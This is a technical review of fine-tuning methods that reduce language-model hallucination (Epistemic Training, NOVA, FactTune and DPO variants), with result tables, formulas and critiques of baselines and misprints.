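For the untuned model, this is 0.988 × 63.1 × 0.296, or about 18.5. After Epistemic Training, it is 0.707 × 10.5 × 0.766, or about 5.7. Both figures are approximate because precision is averaged over answers of different lengths. The precision scores must exclude refusals, because the randomly filtered Mistral model scored 52.1% on plots despite declining two thirds of the prompts. That score would be impossible if refusals counted as fully supported or fully unsupported.

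| Mistral, biographies | Precision | Claims per answer | Abstention rate | Supported claims per prompt | Unsupported claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Gold text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Gold text, probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Own text, random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Own text, MiniCheck | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
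| Own text, probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Epistemic Training removed 96% of the unsupported claims and 69% of the supported ones. The drop from 44 errors to two may suit someone who has to verify every statement, but someone who wants to learn about a person gets less than a third as many supported facts.

The 47-point gain in precision therefore overstates the benefit of choosing better claims. Random filtering alone raised precision to 53.4%, about half of the gain, and accounted for 94% of the fall in unsupported claims. Choosing claims with the probe added the other 23 points. Compared with random filtering, the probe raised supported claims from 4.8 to 5.7 per prompt and lowered unsupported claims from 4.2 to 1.7. Compared with MiniCheck, it removed about 0.7 more unsupported claims per prompt without losing supported ones. The results were similar for Llama 2's biographies,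 which had about 7 supported claims per prompt under either check, but 3.8 unsupported claims with the probe and 4.7 with MiniCheck.

Even the random filter depends partly on factuality. It picks claims at random, but the number it keeps for each subject depends on how many claims passed the real checks, so its training answers are probably longer for subjects the model knows well. The study also lacks a simpler baseline, an untuned model instructed to write roughly ten claims and decline when unsure.

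Developers can also use a probe to block finished answers instead of filtering training data. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) tried this with a model that answers questions about images. In one test, blocking reduced wrong answers from 73.5% to 8.9% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 20.7% to 9.9%. Filtering training data has a similar trade-off, but blocking answers leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can adjust the filter without retraining.

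### Less detailed claims

Two datasets with the same number of claims can contain different amounts of information. The researchers compared about 100 biography claims on which the probe and MiniCheck disagreed, and found that the probe tended to approve the less detailed ones. For example, among claims about the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe approved "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books", while only MiniCheck approved the claims that he was a geologist and that he became a professor at the University of Halle.

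Claims approved by the probe were also shorter than those approved by MiniCheck for every model and subject. In Mistral's biographies, they averaged 5.8 words, compared with 7.0 for MiniCheck. A vague claim is easier to get right, so some of the probe's higher precision may come from teaching the model to be vague.

Two annotators rated the detail in 100 of the biographies that Mistral wrote after Epistemic Training, without considering accuracy. They gave 0 for a refusal or a trivial answer, 1 for a vague one and 2 for a detailed one. The average was 0.95, and only 37 biographies got a 2 from both annotators. One that scored 0 was "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Statements like this count towards the 5.7 supported claims per prompt, so that count probably understates the loss of useful information.

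The probe also approved many claims that the references did not support. In the biography training data, Wikipedia supported 79% to 86% of the claims that passed the probe, and on plots the figure for Gemma was 64%. Some of the unsupported claims were true but missing from the article or misjudged by MiniCheck. Others were false, including the claim that George Washington's mother remarried. Models trained on this less accurate data still wrote more accurate answers than models trained on data that had passed MiniCheck. The researchers attribute this to familiarity. Vagueness could also have contributed, and separating the two effects would require training sets matched for both detail and number of claims.

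### Rare subjects, other domains and short questions

If the probe helps by removing unfamiliar claims, it should help most with subjects that rarely appear in pretraining data. The models' developers had not released that data, so the researchers counted how often each test subject appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text and books. They divided the subjects into four equal groups by frequency. The table shows how many points of precision the probe gained over MiniCheck on biographies, using the models' own text.

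| People, by frequency | Mistral | Llama 2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 19.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| Second quarter | 18.9 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Most frequent quarter | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

The probe helped least with the most famous people, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But for medical terms the gain was about the same at every frequency, and for plots it was small throughout. The biography gains are also larger than the main results imply. Mistral's average about 15 points, while the overall difference was 7, so the researchers probably calculated the two differently. The pattern across frequencies is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

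Epistemic Training can only draw on what the model has already learned. If the model has learned little about a field, the training may just teach it to decline requests about that field. The researchers warn that a model could learn to decline requests for biographies of people from some groups more often because its pretraining data covers those groups poorly.

They also tested whether training on one kind of text improves another. The table gives precision in percent.

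| Trained on → tested on | Mistral, untuned | Mistral, MiniCheck | Mistral, probe | Llama 2, untuned | Llama 2, MiniCheck | Llama 2, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots → biographies | 29.6 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 31.6 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Medical → biographies | 29.6 | 50.5 | 56.8 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Biographies → plots | 13.6 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Medical → plots | 13.6 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 46.4 |
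| Biographies → medical | 34.6 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 33.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Plots → medical | 34.6 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 33.2 | 47.1 | 45.2 |

Precision usually rose, though by less than with training on the same kind of text. It fell only for Llama 2 on plots after training on medical terms. The probe beat MiniCheck in 11 of the 12 comparisons and averaged 2.4 points higher across all 12.

Some of the transfer between tasks may have come from the models learning to say less. After training on plots, Mistral made only 14 claims per biography and declined 45% of the prompts. These tests did not include the random filter, so they can't separate the effect of brevity from that of better selection. Brevity cannot explain Mistral's gain on plot summaries after training on biographies with the probe. Its precision rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, though it still made ten claims per summary and declined only 2.5%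 of the prompts. But its starting score was oddly low compared with Llama 2's 47.4%, so a poor baseline may account for some of the gain.

The probe had no advantage on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Mistral answered 68.3% of them correctly before fine-tuning. With MiniCheck, it declined 19% of the questions and was right on 72.9% of those it attempted, or about 59% of all questions. With the probe, it declined 22% and was right on 71.0% of those it attempted, or about 56% of all questions. Llama 2's share of all questions answered correctly fell further, from 60% to 30% with MiniCheck and 25% with the probe. Training on gold text cut Mistral's score to 44.2% without any refusals, much as one would expect from the controlled experiments on unfamiliar facts.

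### Whether the probe reads beliefs

The researchers describe the probe as showing what a model believes to be true. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so if it marks a statement as true it marks the negation as false.
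- **Uniformity:** the same method can read it in every subject area.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

The study provides evidence mainly for accuracy. It doesn't test negated claims, which made earlier probes fail. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to their tests, the accuracy of one such probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The study also doesn't establish uniformity, because it trained a separate probe for each combination of model, subject area and text source. The transfer results above concern the fine-tuned models' answers, not the probes. *Not One Belief* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that signals of truthfulness generalise poorly between datasets. To test use, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change with it.

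Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. They distinguish two kinds of false answer. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training data. This second answer draws on a strong association, much as recalling a true fact does.

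To tell the two kinds of error apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of attention from the person's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name. They then tested existing detection methods on both kinds. On Llama 3 8B, the methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 for guesses and 0.48 to 0.69 for false associations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False associations made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects.

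This could explain why the probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* helped least with famous people. Errors about obscure people are mostly guesses, which a probe can detect. Errors about famous people are more often false associations, which look like knowledge in the model's hidden states.

Much of what a probe detects may also be the model's confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that accounting for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. The probe may not need the model's own hidden states either. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own states gave no advantage, perhaps because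 models tend to get the same questions right. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did not compare its probe with output confidence or with a probe on another model, so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on the model's private knowledge.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use a stricter standard to test whether a model has adopted a planted false fact. They check whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, whether it maintains the fact when another model argues against it, and whether its hidden states resemble those for genuine knowledge. A probe tests only the hidden states. It also has only two labels, so a claim it rejects may be one the model treats as false or one the model knows nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a valid truth probe should make no prediction for claims that a model could not have learned.

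"Familiarity" is therefore a better word than "belief" for what the probe measures. Familiarity may be the right criterion for filtering training data, since training on unfamiliar claims causes much of the harm, but a familiar falsehood can pass. For example, a probe might well accept the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, whereas MiniCheck, given his Wikipedia page, should reject it. Keeping only claims that pass both checks would address both problems, but the study did not test this.

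## NOVA: keeping the instruction examples a model already understands

Epistemic Training filters individual claims in text that the model wrote itself. General instruction data comes with answers written by people or another model, and developers usually filter it by keeping or dropping whole examples. An early method had a strong model rate each example for quality. NOVA, a later method, also measures how familiar each example is to the model that will train on it.

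### Rating examples for general quality

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, filtered the Alpaca collection, whose 52,002 answers come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT read each instruction with its answer and rated the answer's "accuracy" from 0 to 5. The researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned the original Llama on them.

The rating prompt does not define accuracy and includes no reference text, so a score reflects ChatGPT's overall assessment of an answer. A fluent false answer can score well if ChatGPT does not detect the error. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and the researchers link this to the model's weaker results on coding.

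The main experiments measured how well the models followed instructions and did not test for hallucination. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the model trained on filtered data above models trained on all the data or on a random subset of the same size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% with filtered data, 36.9% with random data and 40.9% with all the data.

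He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FiNE*, did measure hallucination after this kind of filtering. They fine-tuned Yi-1.5, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, on Chinese instructions answered by GPT-4. They then tested it on HalluQA, a set of 450 misleading or difficult questions, many about Chinese history and culture.

| Training data | Answers without hallucination | Instruction following (out of 10) |
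|---|---|---|
| All examples | 46.0% | 4.12 |
| AlpaGasus filter | 42.9% | 4.29 |
| Random subset of equal size | 47.3% | 4.19 |

The AlpaGasus filter improved instruction following, but the model trained on the filtered examples hallucinated more than one trained on random examples. The gap is 20 questions out of 450, which could be due to chance. Still, the result is no reason to expect a general quality filter to reduce hallucination.

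### Measuring how much sampled answers differ

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* that quality filters may even make hallucination worse. These filters often select detailed, expert answers, which may contain facts the model never learned, and the controlled experiments showed that training on such facts increases hallucination. NOVA therefore selects examples that are both high-quality and familiar to the model.

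It starts by sampling ten answers to each instruction from the pretrained model, with a few solved examples in the prompt to show the format. If the model has learned the relevant facts, the ten answers should mean much the same. To measure this, NOVA takes the hidden state at the last word piece of each answer, in the network's last layer. This list of numbers, the answer's embedding *e*, represents its meaning. The covariance matrix describes how the *K* embeddings vary around their mean *μ*:

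Σ = 1 ÷ (*K* − 1) × the sum over all answers of (*e* − *μ*)(*e* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup>

Si and colleagues treat the embeddings as draws from a multivariate normal distribution and use its entropy as the measure of spread. For an instruction *q* and embeddings with *d* numbers each, this is

spread(*q*) = ½ log det Σ + *d*/2 × (log 2π + 1)

The determinant of Σ is the product of its eigenvalues *λ*, which are the variances of the embeddings along *d* perpendicular directions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

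spread(*q*) = ½ × (log *λ*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *λ*<sub>d</sub>) + *d*/2 × (log 2π + 1)

The published paper sums the eigenvalues in this last step instead of their logarithms. This is a printing error, because it makes the two lines unequal. The correct form appears in *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for detecting hallucinations that Si and colleagues cite.

Even the corrected formula needs a small addition before it can be computed. Ten embeddings can vary in at most nine directions, but each Llama 3 8B embedding has 4,096 numbers, so at least 4,087 eigenvalues are zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *INSIDE* avoids this by using a ten-by-ten matrix of the answers and adding 0.001 to each number on its diagonal. An implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) adds the same constant. Si and colleagues do not mention such a step.

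### Matching the target answer to a group

Low spread shows that the model answers consistently, but the answer in the training example, called the target, may still be unfamiliar to it. NOVA counts how many of the sampled answers have the same meaning as the target. To compare meanings, Si and colleagues use a small entailment classifier and treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. They say hidden states are unsuitable for this comparison because the target comes from a person or another model.

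The classifier first sorts the sampled answers into groups of equivalent answers. It then compares the target with every sampled answer, and NOVA assigns the target to the group in which the largest share of answers is equivalent to it. The match score of the target *r* is the size of that group as a share of all the samples:

match(*r*) = answers in the target's group ÷ all sampled answers

As an invented example, suppose the instruction is "What is the largest moon of Saturn?" and the target is "Saturn's largest moon is Titan." Of ten sampled answers, six name Titan, three name Ganymede and one names Rhea. The classifier marks five of the six Titan answers as equivalent to the target and misses one with unusual wording.

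| Group | Sampled answers | Equivalent to the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Ganymede | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhea | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target joins the Titan group, so its match score is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. Counting only direct matches would have given 0.5, so the grouping corrects the classifier's mistake. But small groups are vulnerable to the opposite mistake. If the classifier also wrongly accepted the Rhea answer, that group's share would be 1 out of 1, the target would join it, and the match score would drop to 0.1.

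The formulas also don't cover a target that matches nothing. If the target named Iapetus, all three shares would be zero, and an arbitrary choice among the tied groups could give the target a score of 0.6. Si and colleagues clearly intend a score near zero, so an implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

NOVA doesn't check whether the target response is true, so, like other internal checks, it can favour a false response that is familiar to the model. Consistent errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times.

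### Combining familiarity with quality

A familiar example has a high match score and a low spread, so NOVA divides one by the other:

familiarity(*q*, *r*) = match(*r*) ÷ spread(*q*)

The paper swaps the arguments of the two scores, writing the match score as a function of the instruction and the spread as a function of the target. The scores' definitions show that this is another misprint.

The ratio ranks examples correctly only if the spread is positive. With the logarithms restored, 4,096 dimensions and 0.001 added to each eigenvalue, the spread is roughly −8,300. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so the best-matched examples would get the lowest scores. The version without logarithms is always positive and approaches a constant when the answers agree, as Si and colleagues describe, so it is unclear which version their experiments used. Anyone reimplementing NOVA could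 avoid the problem by ranking examples on spread and match separately.

For quality, the researchers trained a small reward model on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised. It learned to predict a score based on how heavily the experts had edited each example. NOVA then ranks all examples twice and averages the ranks:

final rank = ½ × (familiarity rank + quality rank)

An example that ranks 1,000th for familiarity and 9,000th for quality gets a final rank of 5,000. Averaging ranks removes the need to put the two scores on a common scale. The developer keeps the top of the list, for example the best 5%, which is 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples.

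### Results on two instruction sets

Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca and on Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers were written by GPT-4. They compared NOVA with three other filters that keep 5% of the examples. IFD selects instructions that are hard for the model to follow, CaR selects for both quality and diversity, and Nuggets selects examples that improve the model's performance on other tasks when given as demonstrations.

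They also tested two kinds of preference tuning after training on all the data. One used FLAME's factuality pairs, and the other, Self-Eval, used pairs based on the model's evaluation of its own answers. The table gives factual precision in percent on 500 biographies and on LongFact, a set of requests for long descriptions of objects and concepts. MT-Bench, scored here out of 100, measures instruction following with GPT-4 as judge.

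| Method | Biographies, Alpaca | Biographies, Alpaca-GPT4 | LongFact, Alpaca | LongFact, Alpaca-GPT4 | MT-Bench, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca-GPT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.4 | 41.9 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 51.9 | 64.3 |
| FLAME pairs | 47.2 | 46.3 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 56.2 |
| Self-Eval pairs | 48.3 | 47.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 60.1 | 65.0 |
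| CaR, 5% | 47.9 | 46.9 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 48.2 | 47.2 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 50.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 60.5 | 64.6 |

NOVA had the highest precision on both tests and both datasets. Compared with training on all the data, it raised precision by 8 to 9 points on biographies and about 5 on LongFact. It beat the next-best filter by 2 to 3 points on each test. A lead of 2 points on 500 biographies could be due to chance, but NOVA also came first when the researchers repeated the Alpaca experiment with the first Llama and with Qwen 2. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, NOVA raised biography precision on Alpaca-GPT4 from 53.7% to 60.9%.

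Preference tuning reduced hallucination but made the models worse at following instructions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLAME, because it leaves out the helpfulness pairs that FLAME uses to prevent this loss. IFD and Nuggets scored almost the same as NOVA on MT-Bench with Alpaca, so NOVA's advantage there is not specific to familiarity.

The improvement in biographies did not come from saying less. Every model answered every prompt, and NOVA's biographies contained slightly more claims than those of the model trained on all the data. Multiplying claims by precision gives a rough count of supported and unsupported claims per biography:

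| Training on Alpaca-GPT4 | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 32.0 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 42.3 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| NOVA, 5% | 33.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Nuggets produced more correct information than NOVA, but also about a third more false or unsupported claims. Part of NOVA's lead in precision may therefore come from writing shorter biographies than the other filtered models.

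Si and colleagues also tested the models on questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, which they call a test of faithfulness. With 5% of the data, NOVA raised the average score from 39.9 to 44.8 on Alpaca and from 38.1 to 45.3 on Alpaca-GPT4. The grader compared each answer with a reference answer, so these scores measure correctness more directly than agreement with the passages.

### Why the gain shrinks as more data is kept

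The smallest subset gave the largest gain in factuality. The table shows biography precision in percent for each filter and share of examples retained. Training on all the data gave 42.4% for Alpaca and 41.9% for Alpaca-GPT4.

| Filter | Alpaca, 5% | Alpaca, 10% | Alpaca, 15% | Alpaca-GPT4, 5% | Alpaca-GPT4, 10% | Alpaca-GPT4, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 48.1 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
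| CaR | 47.9 | 45.2 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Nuggets | 48.2 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| NOVA | 50.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |

On Alpaca, NOVA lost 4.4 points of precision between the 5% and 15% subsets, and the other three filters lost 3.9 to 5.9. NOVA adds examples in order of rank, so its larger subsets include less familiar and lower-quality examples. This could explain its loss, but the other filters lost a similar amount without ranking examples by familiarity.

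The amount of training may therefore matter in itself. With three passes through the data and 16 examples per step, training on 5% of Alpaca takes about 490 steps, while training on the full set takes about 9,750. More steps give the model more opportunity to learn unfamiliar facts, and Gekhman and colleagues saw the damage appear when models learned such facts.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted short factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then trained five Llama models on different amounts of each kind. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples for every kind. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored about 9 points lower after training on 1,920 facts it didn't know than after training on 240.

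The pattern does not hold in every case. With the first Llama, NOVA's biography precision was 43.6%, 43.2% and 44.1% as the share of data it kept grew from 5% to 15%. On the questions with retrieved passages, Llama 3 trained on Alpaca improved as NOVA kept more data, from 44.8 at 5% to 48.4 at 15%. Keeping very few examples may work better for answering from memory than for answering from a supplied passage.

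### The missing random subset

Si and colleagues did not compare NOVA with a random subset of the same size. Its gain over training on all the data may therefore come partly from using 95% fewer examples, as well as from choosing familiar ones.

Their tests with parts of NOVA removed provide a partial substitute. All the subsets below contain 5% of Alpaca-GPT4.

| Selection | Biography precision | MT-Bench |
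|---|---|---|
| All data, for comparison | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Quality and match, no spread | 47.6% | 64.1 |
| Quality and spread, no match | 48.3% | 63.8 |
| Full NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6% | 48.6 |

Selecting by quality alone added only 1.8 points to biography precision, so a small dataset alone is not enough to produce NOVA's result. The researchers also tried sampling at temperature 0, which makes all ten answers identical and removes most of the information about familiarity. Precision on Alpaca-GPT4 was 43.6%, again close to the score from training on all the data.

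However, the quality-only subset is not a neutral control, because its answers may be more detailed and less familiar than average. If they are, a random subset would do better. IFD, CaR and Nuggets, which don't score familiarity, reached about 47% with the same number of examples. Familiarity would account for about 3 of the 8.6 points gained on Alpaca-GPT4 if a random subset matched those methods, and almost 7 if it only matched the quality-only subset. Epistemic Training gives a reason not to assume the higher figure, since its random control produced about half the gain for Mistral's biographies.

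The evidence that familiarity helps is stronger than the evidence for NOVA's way of measuring it. Replacing the entropy of the hidden states with the average perplexity of the answers, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words, lowered precision from 50.5% to 48.4%. Using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model lowered it only to 49.8%, a difference too small to show that the model's own hidden states are better. Matching the target without first grouping the answers gave 47.3%, slightly worse than leaving out the match score.

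### Why familiarity alone was not enough

Selecting only by familiarity gave the most accurate biographies, but the MT-Bench score fell to 48.6, 16 points below full NOVA. Si and colleagues explain that familiarity doesn't measure other useful properties of an example, such as how complex the instruction is and how well written the answer is.

Among NOVA's examples from Alpaca, the most familiar is a request for a word opposite in meaning to "assured", with the answer "Doubtful." The least familiar is a request for five songs for a summer party. The model may know all five songs, but ten sampled playlists will almost never be equivalent to each other or to the target. The score therefore measures how narrowly an instruction determines its answer as well as how familiar the facts are. A filter based on it removes open-ended tasks, which a general assistant has to learn to handle.

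The quality model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The top example under the combined ranking asks for a small Python dictionary in JSON format, which involves no facts about the world. The bottom example asks how to impress a customer, and the target response is to listen carefully and keep promises. That advice is unlikely to be new to a language model, so the example probably ranks low because the question can be answered in many ways.

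The familiarity-only model's 55.6% precision should also be treated with caution, because training on many one-word answers could make a model write shorter biographies, and Si and colleagues do not report the number of claims for this version. The most familiar examples may also not be the most useful. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% after training on 1,920 partly known facts, 53.9% after the same number of well-known facts and 45.5% after unknown ones. NOVA ranks the most familiar examples first, and Si and colleagues did not test whether a middle range would work better.

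### The cost of sampling

NOVA samples ten answers per example, or about 520,000 for Alpaca, whereas AlpaGasus needs one rating per example. Each example can also require up to 110 entailment checks, two for each of the 45 pairs of sampled answers and two for each sampled answer paired with the target. That is up to 5.7 million checks for the whole collection.

The checks take little compute because the classifier has only 0.3 billion parameters, and replacing it with GPT-4o did not improve the results. Sampling more than ten answers brought little extra benefit. The sampling and scoring happen once, before training, and do not slow the finished model. But familiarity depends on what each model learned in pretraining, so a developer who switches to another base model has to sample and score the whole collection again.

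## FactTune and F-DPO: ranking answers by factuality instead of deleting them

NOVA and the other filters discard unwanted examples, while preference tuning keeps the less accurate answers as counterexamples. FactTune (Tian et al., 2023) was the original method. F-DPO (Chaduvula et al., 2026) adds factuality labels to existing preference pairs.

### From two biographies to a training signal

Suppose a model writes two biographies of Ada Morrow, the invented botanist, and a labelling model checks them against the encyclopedia article.

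| Claim | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Botanist | Botanist |
| Birthplace | Dundee | Aberdeen (false) |
| Work | Mosses of Skye | Mosses of Orkney (false) |
| Year of death | 1931 (false) | 1938 |
| Share of claims supported | 75% | 50% |

Biography A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one, although A gives the wrong year of death. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on such pairs with this loss:

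loss = −log σ(*β* × *m*)

*m* = log [π(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − log [π(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the preferred answer (the "winner") and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one (the "loser"). π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. The margin *m* measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A higher value of the constant *β* keeps the model closer to its frozen copy.

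Suppose *β* is 0.1. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises A's log-probability by 3 and lowers B's by 7, *m* becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The strength of the next training step on this pair is proportional to σ(−*βm*), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet rank correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it can also fall when both answers become less probable, as long as B's log-probability falls more.

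The formula comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem, in which the best model's probabilities are

π(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) × *e*<sup>*r* ÷ *β*</sup> ÷ *Z*

*Z* is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r* = *β* log(π ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>) + *β* log *Z*. Subtracting the second answer's reward from the first's cancels *Z* and leaves *βm*. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, sets the probability of preferring the first answer to σ of that difference. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so no separate reward model is needed.

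Because the loss treats each answer as a whole, the pair about Ada Morrow also rewards the false year 1931 and penalizes the true year 1938. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this by ignoring false sentences in preferred answers and true sentences in rejected ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a wide range of topics. The share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with masking. The same classifier labelled the training data and produced these scores. On FActScore, which was not used for labelling, masking added only 2 points to precision (23.4% to 25.6%).

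### How FactTune scores its training answers

Tian and colleagues built one dataset of biographies and another of answers to medical questions. For the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model wrote ten biographies of each of 288 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. Comparing every two responses to the same prompt gives 12,960 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers, minus any ties.

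FactTune compares two scores for ranking the answers. The reference-based score is FActScore, with Wikipedia as the reference. The confidence-based score is the internal check, which samples 20 answers to a question about each claim, finds the share in the largest group of matching answers, and averages that share over all claims.

The conference version of the paper, published in 2024, also tests "expected confidence", which squares each group's share of the answers and adds the results. If 70% of the answers give 1955 as a birth year and 30% give 1953, this score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the original score is 0.7. If each answer's share equals its chance of being correct, 0.58 is the chance that a randomly sampled answer is correct. The two scores gave similar results.

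The first Llama produced both the training answers and the confidence scores, even when the model being trained was Llama 2. The confidence scores therefore measure the trained model's own knowledge only in the experiments on the first Llama.

### FactTune's results

In the 2023 version, Tian and colleagues reported that FactTune with the reference-based score made fewer factual errors than Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B. The error rate was 58% lower on biographies (10.5% versus 25.2%) and 40% lower on medical questions (21.7% versus 36.4%). Wrong facts per biography fell from 6.4 to 2.0, and correct ones fell from 19.0 to 17.1. In medical answers, wrong facts fell from 5.5 to 3.5, and correct ones rose from 9.6 to 12.5. With the confidence-based score, the error rate fell by 39% on biographies and 19% on medical questions.

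The conference version tests on more people (125 instead of 59) and more medical conditions (100 instead of 50). Its abstract gives error reductions of 53% and 50%, but the error rates in its results table imply a 47% reduction for biographies. The table below shows those results for Llama 2 7B, with the average number of facts per answer.

| Method | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Biographies: error rate | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong | Medical: error rate |
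|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all sampled answers | 13.5 | 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 37.3% |
| Meta's chat version | 21.4 | 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 38.1% |
| ITI | 13.3 | 5.6 | 28.8% | 9.4 | 4.3 | 31.0% |
| DoLa | 13.3 | 6.5 | 31.6% | 9.9 | 6.1 | 37.3% |
| FactTune, reference-based | 19.3 | 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 19.1% |
| FactTune, confidence-based | 11.7 | 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 29.4% |

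ITI and DoLa change how a model produces text without retraining it. ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the hidden states in a direction associated with correct claims, and DoLa compares the predictions of different layers. The researchers applied both to the SFT model.

With the reference-based score, FactTune produced more correct facts and fewer wrong ones than SFT on both tasks. With the confidence-based score, it did so only on medical questions. On biographies it produced fewer of both, and its error rate was only about 1 point below the chat version's.

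FActScore both ranked the training answers and scored the results, so a model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To check for this, Tian and colleagues hired people to compare answers with Wikipedia. In this human evaluation, FactTune with the reference-based score raised the first Llama's accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

The FactTune model started from the pretrained Llama 2 and learned only one kind of task, so the main comparison with the chat version does not show how much FactTune would improve a finished assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the reference-based method to the chat version, its error rate fell by only about 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions.

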